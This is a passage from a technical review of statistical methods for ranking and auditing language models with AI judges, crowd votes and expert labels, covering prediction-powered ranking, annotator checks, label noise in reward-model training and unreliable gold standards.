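
(average loss on human votes − λ × average loss on judge votes, same pairs) + λ × average loss on judge votes, other pairs,

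where the loss measures how badly a set of scores predicts the votes. They applied it to 16,000 Chatbot Arena votes on 20 models, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. The judge made each human vote worth 1.20 to 1.25 votes, which saves 17–20% of them. Across several judges the gain was 20–35%, a saving of up to about a quarter.

Chatzi and colleagues corrected win rates directly and reported a rank-set for each model, which is the range of positions it could plausibly hold. A model's best possible rank is one plus the number of models that are clearly better. They tested the method on 12 models, using rankings from 6,336 human votes as the reference. GPT-4's votes alone gave a most likely rank that differed from the reference for seven models, including the top two. Correcting GPT-4's votes with 990 human votes, 15 for each pair of models, reduced that to three. Corrected votes from GPT-4 or Claude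 3 Opus also improved on the 990 human votes alone, but corrected votes from GPT-3.5 did not.

Both methods assume that the choice of pairs does not depend on earlier votes. Real leaderboards often violate this assumption by favouring new models or close contests. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (Sargent, Sun and colleagues, 2026) corrects for this by weighting the votes by inverse probability. Its method, PP-Rank, also fits λ. Sargent, Sun and colleagues tested it on ten models with 10,000 simulated human votes per run. The table shows the lowest coverage of nominal 90% intervals across all score differences.

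| How the platform chose pairs | Human votes, unweighted | PPI++ | PP-Rank | Cut in squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly among the current top five | 40% | 0% | 88% | 36% |
| Mostly models with close scores | 50% | 0% | 88% | 33% |
| Chatbot Arena's 2024 rule | 88% | 86% | 87% | 30% |
| Variant of its 2025 rule | 72% | 17% | 88% | 34% |

The last column compares PP-Rank with human votes given the same inverse weights. PPI++ fails because a Bradley–Terry model never fits preferences perfectly. Pairs that are compared often therefore pull the scores towards their own results, and a larger sample does not fix this. PP-Rank's gain is equivalent to roughly 40–55% more votes, clearly more than Boyeau and colleagues found. But the "human" votes came from a reward model, which scores answers automatically and is probably easier for a judge to predict than people are.

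Sargent and colleagues also used the judge to reduce the number of comparisons with expensive models. In a separate simulation with four models, this cut evaluation costs by 53% without losing precision when the judge's predictions matched the true preference probabilities, but by only 14% with a mediocre judge. Rankings on real leaderboards are likely to remain somewhat uncertain. In October 2026, the top model on Arena's mathematics leaderboard could have ranked anywhere from 1st to 29th.

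Choosing prompts well may save more labelling than correcting votes would. In *Sample Efficient Ranking of Language Models Using Pairwise Comparisons*, Basu Roy Chowdhury, Kidambi and colleagues (2026) use an AI model to predict which prompts will make people express a clear preference. People vote on the models' answers to those prompts until the evidence for one model passes a threshold, and a sorting algorithm decides which models to compare next. The method ranked models accurately with about 7–22% of the evaluation budget. Bad predictions waste votes but do not raise the limit on the probability of naming the wrong winner in a comparison. However, the method does not correct bias in the votes, so if the crowd favours longer answers, it would reach the wrong ranking with fewer votes.

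In *Human-Anchored Inference for Ranking New Models with Large Language Model Judges*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use a correction learned from older models to rank a new model that has no trusted votes yet. Their method, ANCHOR, estimates how strongly each judge responds to differences in human scores and how that judge's votes depend on features of the answers. When they held out each of 20 Chatbot Arena models in turn, ANCHOR misplaced the held-out model by 0.55 positions on average, compared with 0.85 for an adapted version of Chatzi and colleagues' method. *Valid Inference with Synthetic Data via Task Exchangeability* (2026) also calibrates a judge on past models.

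There is a limit to how precise more judge votes can make such a ranking. Doubling every human score and halving every judge's sensitivity would leave the judges' votes unchanged, so human votes are needed to determine how far apart the models are. The method also relies on the judges treating new and old models alike, after accounting for the recorded features. When Zhou and colleagues simulated a preference for length that those features did not capture, the new model's rank shifted.

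### Checking each annotator

A company may want to find careless annotators as well as correct the overall result. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, assume that an annotator considers some share of pairs carefully and guesses on the rest. They calculated how many pairs an expert must inspect to tell a fully careful annotator from one who guesses on 10% or 20% of pairs. On three of four preference data sets, it took about 100 to 500 pairs per annotator to reduce the test's error to a reasonable level. These figures are for the best case, where it is known how the whole population would vote on each pair. Checking an annotator who labels 1,000 pairs a week would mean inspecting a few hundred of those pairs every week.

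Detecting an annotator who sometimes guesses takes many inspected pairs because even careful people often disagree. Suppose careful annotators and experts each choose the more popular answer 80% of the time. They then agree on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of pairs. An annotator who guesses on a fifth of the pairs still agrees with the expert on 64.4%. Detecting that difference four times in five, with a 5% false-alarm rate, takes more than 1,000 inspected pairs.

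Liu and colleagues propose showing annotators some pairs twice. If careful annotators repeat their choice 95% of the time, one who guesses on a fifth of pairs repeats it 86% of the time. By the same calculation, about 50 repeated pairs would be enough to tell them apart. The test needs no experts, but it can't detect a consistent bias, because someone who always picks the longer answer without reading either would repeat every choice.

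Correcting a win rate takes far fewer expert choices than certifying each annotator. Certifying 100 annotators with 200 checks each would take 20,000 expert choices, while the correction in the example above needed only 300, drawn at random from all the annotators' work. Those 300 would include only about three pairs per annotator, too few to judge anyone's work.

### Preference labels as training data

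Developers also use crowd votes to train reward models, so that a chatbot can learn to produce answers that score highly. In the running example, the majority of three votes mislabels about 2,170 of the 10,000 pairs, and about 2,030 of those errors favour the longer answer. A reward model trained on these labels would learn to reward length. Subtracting 19 points from A's win rate corrects the win rate but leaves the labels unchanged.

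Liu and colleagues list three remedies that researchers have tried: removing suspect pairs, training with loss functions that are less sensitive to wrong labels, and label smoothing, which replaces a certain label of 1 with something like 0.9. They cite reports of noise above 20% in many preference data sets. These remedies suit random errors best. If raters flip a share ε of labels at random, a true preference probability p becomes

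(1 − 2ε)p + ε,

which is above one half whenever p is, as long as ε is below one half. The reward model then sees weaker preferences but the right winners. A shared taste for length can change the winner.

If the developer keeps only the pairs on which all three raters agree, this removes 27% of the data but lowers the share of wrong labels only from 21.7% to 20.1%. The raters agree just as often on the misleading pairs as on the others.

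Expert labels can help here too, through regression calibration. In the example, experts prefer A in 71% of the pairs where the crowd prefers A, and in 4.5% of those where it prefers B. A developer could train on these probabilities instead of 1s and 0s. That would remove the excess credit for A on average, but it would still give the same label to a good long answer and a misleading one. Telling them apart requires features that predict when the crowd is wrong, and enough expert choices to fit a model to those features. Xu and colleagues fitted the length correction for an AI judge to human verdicts in this way, though they used it for evaluation, not training.

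Another option is to correct the training loss, as Boyeau and colleagues do for Bradley–Terry scores. For any reward model fixed in advance, the corrected loss equals, on average, the loss computed with expert labels on every pair. But if experts label 3% of pairs, each expert correction has a weight of about 33, and a large network could fit the noise in those few hundred corrections. A ranking of 20 models is much less prone to this overfitting because it has only 19 free scores.

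Errors left in the reward model can grow later, because the chatbot learns to produce whatever scores well. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk cite experiments in which optimising too hard against an imperfect reward model made the true quality of the answers worse. Developers can look for remaining errors by holding out some expert-labelled pairs from training and checking whether the reward model prefers longer answers more often than the experts do. They should repeat the check on answers from the trained chatbot, which may differ in style from the original pairs.

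## When the expert labels are themselves unreliable

Experts misread answers, share habits of judgment and disagree with one another. In their recommendations for research with medical records, *Guidance of development, validation, and evaluation of algorithms for populating health status*, Wang, Jin and colleagues (2024) note that a true gold standard is rarely available and that an imperfect one can bias estimates of accuracy.

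Suppose a slower review by a senior panel would overturn 9% of the experts' verdicts in the running example. Items that the experts accept but the panel would reject make up 7% of the pool, and items that the experts reject but the panel would accept make up 2%. The true rate is then 0.55 by the panel's standard and 0.60 by the experts'.

### Expert error passes through in full

Let Z be the label an item should have under the intended standard. The regression estimator computed with the experts' labels, minus the same estimator computed with Z, is

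[Ȳₙ + λ(S̄_N − S̄ₙ)] − [Z̄ₙ + λ(S̄_N − S̄ₙ)] = Ȳₙ − Z̄ₙ.

The judge's labels cancel on average, so the estimate is off by the experts' average error for any λ. This applies to the difference estimator (λ = 1), inversion (λ = 1/J) and linear calibration. Fitting λ to Y instead of Z makes little difference, because S̄_N − S̄ₙ averages zero over random subsamples. Inversion with external labels has the same problem, because it uses the judge's sensitivity and specificity as measured against the experts' labels.

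The confidence interval does not reveal the error, because its width depends on how much Y − λS varies, not on whether Y is right. With 300 expert labels the interval is typically about 0.556 to 0.644, and with 3,000 it is 0.585 to 0.615, so both exclude 0.55. If the senior panel would instead have accepted 66% of the answers, the raw judge rate would have been right and the correction would have added a six-point error.

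An expert bias that affects two models equally cancels when the analyst subtracts one model's rate from the other's. If the experts favour one model's style, the bias remains in the difference, as it does when a judge's errors differ between models.

Experts should also label without seeing the judge's verdict. If they adopted its verdict on a random fifth of the answers, their acceptance rate would rise from 0.60 to 0.612. The judge's ρ² would rise from 0.385 to 0.48, so the analyst would report a narrower interval around a worse estimate. The specialists who reviewed the guidance by Wang and colleagues considered it unimportant to blind reviewers of medical records and dropped that recommendation. Omitting it seems a mistake when experts are checking an AI judge.

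### Slips, shared habits and real disagreement

On a scale from 1 to 10, careless errors that are as often too high as too low only add noise. On yes-or-no labels they also cause bias, because a common label has more chances to flip than a rare one. If experts flip a random 5% of labels, a true rate of 0.60 becomes 0.59. If they flip only 1% when 1% of outputs are harmful, the expected rate is

0.01 × 0.99 + 0.99 × 0.01 = 1.98%,

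almost double the true figure. About half of the outputs that they call harmful are then slips. Having a second expert independently check every output labelled harmful, and counting only those that both call harmful, would bring the expected rate back to 0.99%.

Adding a second expert does not correct a bias that both experts share, such as trusting confident answers, just as adding more crowd votes does not remove preferences that the crowd shares.

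Experts can also disagree because the question has no single right answer. *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* distinguishes ambiguity, where an instruction gives too little context, from vagueness, where a concept such as "stereotype" is poorly defined. In either case the analyst has to decide what the true rate means. Suppose the answers in the running example fall into three groups.

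| Share of answers | Share of experts who would accept each one |
|---|---|
| 50% | 90% |
| 20% | 60% |
| 30% | 10% |

The average acceptance rate is 60%, and asking one randomly chosen expert per answer estimates it without bias. But 70% of the answers would win a majority if every expert voted. A majority vote of three experts accepts 62% of the answers on average and a vote of five accepts 63%, so the size of the panel affects the result even if no expert makes a mistake.

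In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) describe another source of variation. A rater who finds both "toxic" and "not toxic" reasonable still has to pick one, and people and AI judges may resolve such cases differently. Researchers cannot tell from forced choices alone how often this happens, even if raters make no errors. Guerdan and colleagues recommend letting raters select every reasonable answer, or adding an option such as "maybe". They warn that the problem also affects prediction-powered inference, because it treats a single forced choice as the gold label.

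In simulations, a decision based on one rating differed from the decision based on the whole population of raters for 30% of items. The final version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, covers 11 real rating tasks and nine commercial models. Judges selected by standard validation, which makes raters choose a single answer, performed up to 31% worse than judges selected by the method that lets raters choose several.

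### More items or more experts per item

Let q be the share of experts who would accept an item. The between-item variance, σ_b², is the variance of q across items, and the within-item variance, σ_w², is the average of q(1 − q). Both equal 0.12 in the three groups above, and they add up to the 0.24 used throughout the running example.

If k different experts label each of n items, drawn afresh for each item, the variance of their average is

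(σ_b² + σ_w²/k)/n.

With a fixed number of ratings m = nk, this becomes

(kσ_b² + σ_w²)/m,

which grows with k. A second opinion on the same item averages out only the disagreement about that item, whereas a label on a new item also averages out differences between items. One expert per item is therefore best when the cost depends only on the number of ratings.

Using the judge's labels weakens this conclusion but does not overturn it. Let r² be the squared correlation between the judge's label and q. With a large pool, the regression estimator replaces σ_b² with σ_b²(1 − r²), because the judge's labels already account for part of the difference between items. Here r² is 0.77, so this term falls from 0.12 to 0.0276. The table shows standard errors in percentage points for 300 ratings and a pool of 10,000.

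| Experts per item | Items labelled | Experts alone | With the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| 2 | 150 | 3.5 | 2.4 |
| 3 | 100 | 4.0 | 2.6 |
| 5 | 60 | 4.9 | 2.9 |

Repeated labels can be worth buying if each item has a preparation cost c₀, such as translating an answer, on top of the cost c_Y of each rating. Minimising the variance for a fixed budget then gives

k = √[(c₀/c_Y) × σ_w²/(σ_b²(1 − r²))].

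If preparation costs as much as one rating, the best number is about two experts per item with the judge and one without.

Some items need more than one label, because single labels cannot separate disagreement between experts from real differences between items. If two experts independently label the same items and disagree on a share d of them, the estimate of σ_w² is d/2. In the example, d would be 24%. An analyst could use 60 of the 300 ratings as second labels on randomly chosen items, which would raise the standard error only from 2.2 to 2.4 points. The 60 pairs would estimate the disagreement rate to within about 11 points.

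These formulas assume a large supply of experts. If only three experts share the work, their personal leniency does not average out as they label more items, and the usual confidence interval omits the resulting error. For example, if acceptance rates vary between experts with a standard deviation of five percentage points, using three experts adds a standard error of 5/√3 = 2.9 points, which raises the total standard error from 2.2 to about 3.7.

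### How expert noise hides a good judge

A judge cannot predict which way an individual expert will go on a disputed item, so disagreement between experts lowers the observed correlation:

observed ρ² = r² × σ_b²/(σ_b² + σ_w²/k).

The fraction on the right is the reliability of the experts' average label. In the example, it is 0.5 for one expert and 0.75 for three, so the same judge has a ρ² of 0.385 against single experts and 0.58 against averages of three. Even a perfect predictor of q could not exceed a ρ² of 0.5 against single experts.

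A team planning to collect single labels should therefore estimate ρ² from single labels. If it used the figure of 0.58 from panels of three, it would plan for about 460 labels to reach a three-point margin, but it would need 660.

A low correlation between AI judges and experts does not prove that the experts are noisy. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026), nine people scored 300 answers from GPT-2, a small and old language model. The average correlation between two raters was 0.967, yet the two AI judges correlated only 0.28 and 0.34 with the raters' average. Noise in the human scores cannot explain the judges' low correlations. The judges were also self-consistent, giving identical scores in all three attempts on 97% and 92% of answers.

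### One judge and two panels

Reliable experts can still measure the wrong thing. In *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, Narayanan (2026) tested this on SummEval, a set of 1,600 news summaries scored separately by three experts and five crowd workers. The judge was Qwen2.5-32B, and the test covered four aspects of quality.

| Comparison | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Judge with expert average | 0.43–0.61 |
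| Judge with crowd average | 0.03–0.07 |
| Expert average with crowd average | 0.01–0.07 |
| One crowd worker with the rest of the crowd | 0.61–0.63 |

The crowd workers agreed with one another, so their scores were not random. The experts predicted those scores no better than the judge did, and making the judge 64 times larger did not improve its predictions. Differences between the 16 summarisation systems explained 18–34% of the variance in the experts' scores, but no more of the variance in the crowd's scores than expected by chance. The crowd's scores depended more on the source article.

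Correcting the judge towards the crowd would make the 16 systems look nearly equal, while correcting it towards the experts would separate them. The squared correlations imply that using the judge would reduce the number of labels needed by up to 37% for expert scores and by less than 1% for crowd scores.

Narayanan does not claim that the experts were right. The experts also followed a different procedure from the crowd, seeing one another's scores before a second round. Their Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement, rose from 0.41 in the first round to 0.71 in the second, compared with 0.49 for the crowd. The experts' high final agreement therefore came partly from discussion, which makes it weaker evidence than independent agreement would be.

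### Corrections with a flawed gold standard

Edwards, Cole and colleagues (2026), in *Risk functions with outcome measurement error*, extended error-rate inversion to the timing of deaths that researchers find by matching patients to death registers. The corrections worked in most simulations when the validation data were accurate, but performed poorly when the gold standard was imperfect, even though it caught 95% of events on time. In such cases, the researchers suggest repeating the correction under a range of plausible error rates as a sensitivity analysis.

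Chew and Williams (2026), in *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*, simulated 50,000 items with automated scores. Two human coders labelled a random tenth of the items. An adjudicator reviewed between a tenth and a quarter of those, and the adjudicator's verdict defined the truth. The table shows results for the average label over 1,000 runs, with typical errors in percentage points.

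| Scenario | Coders treated as gold: coverage | Coders treated as gold: typical error | Two-stage correction: coverage | Two-stage correction: typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful coders | 82% | 0.9 | 95% | 0.6 |
| Moderate noise | 57% | 1.6 | 95% | 1.7 |
| Very noisy coders | 43% | 2.3 | 94% | 3.4 |

With moderate noise, the estimates that treated the coders' labels as correct varied between runs about 2.4 times as much as their intervals implied. This suggests that the coders' bias differed from run to run and that no single interval could account for it. The results were worse for regression coefficients, where intervals based on the coders' labels never contained the true coefficient in any scenario. Combining the two coders did not help because both struggled with the same items.

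The remedy is to apply the difference estimator twice:

estimate = S̄_N + mean (Y − S) over the expert subsample + mean (Z − Y) over the adjudicated items.

The coders' labels act as a second, better judge, and the adjudicated labels correct them. Chew and Williams use fitted predictions in place of S and Y, which reduces the variance. Both stages need known selection probabilities, and even items the coders agree on must have some chance of review.

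Correcting the coders' labels gives honest intervals, but in the two noisier scenarios the uncorrected labels had the smaller typical error. If the senior panel in the running example reviewed 60 of the 300 labelled answers, the correction would remove the five-point bias on average, but the margin of error would grow from 4.4 points to about eight. Any bias in the panel's own labels would remain in the estimate, as before.

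### Do preference labels measure preferences?

In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) make a more basic objection, that many of the human ratings used to train and test AI do not express a stable preference. Survey research since the 1960s has found that people answer questions on which they have no opinion, or form one on the spot from whatever the wording brings to mind. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people probably have stable views when one answer is clearly better, but are concerned about judgements of harm, politics and values.

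One person rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. Another gave 100 and 0 to two differently worded versions of the same request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems. In the data set *PluriHarms* (2026), 16.7% of ratings on equivalent prompts differed by more than 30 points. That figure comes from only three pairs of prompts, and one researcher decided which pairs were equivalent. All the annotators were based in the United States.

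The most important result for estimation comes from Ghafouri and colleagues, who report that removing the more inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. The consistent half also rated prompts 13 points more harmful on average. In an audit, a shift that large would matter more than the judge's six-point bias.

The result is weaker evidence of missing preferences than it appears. The filter compared how much a person's ratings varied within a theme, such as child harm, with how much they varied across random sets of prompts. It did not use repeated ratings of the same prompt. Someone who carefully separated mild from severe cases within a theme could therefore look inconsistent, while someone who rated the whole theme 100 would look consistent. The filter may have selected stricter raters as well as steadier ones. Each simulated majority also came from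 only five people, so the verdict on a closely divided prompt could easily flip. In the detailed counts, keeping only the consistent half reversed the verdict on 17 prompts, and keeping only the inconsistent half reversed it on 11.

Auditors can answer part of the objection by defining the target as the judgement of a named panel under a written rubric. Chew and Williams do this for subjective tasks by defining the true label as the one the adjudication procedure would assign. If an expert would accept an answer three times out of four, a single label is a random draw with an average of 0.75. The panel's average acceptance rate still exists, and the expert's inconsistency only adds to σ_w².

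Ghafouri and colleagues accept that reading for weak preferences, but not for answers with no opinion behind them or answers that depend on irrelevant wording. Fixing the rubric makes the effect of its wording part of the target, so an audit with a different rubric may have a different true rate. If the evidence shows only that five named experts scored one chatbot higher, the definition doesn't justify saying that users prefer it. Chew and Williams likewise say that a claim about anything beyond the procedure needs separate evidence that the procedure measures it.

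Having the same expert label some items again shows how much of the disagreement comes from people changing their own minds. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items before each repeat, and aiming for 15–20 repeats per person. As with crowd annotators, repeats reveal inconsistency but not a consistent habit, such as always taking "helpful" to mean "informative" when the rest of the panel takes it to mean "supportive". Ghafouri and colleagues also recommend interviewing annotators about how they understand the criteria, and replacing broad terms with specific ones such as "accurate" and "complete".
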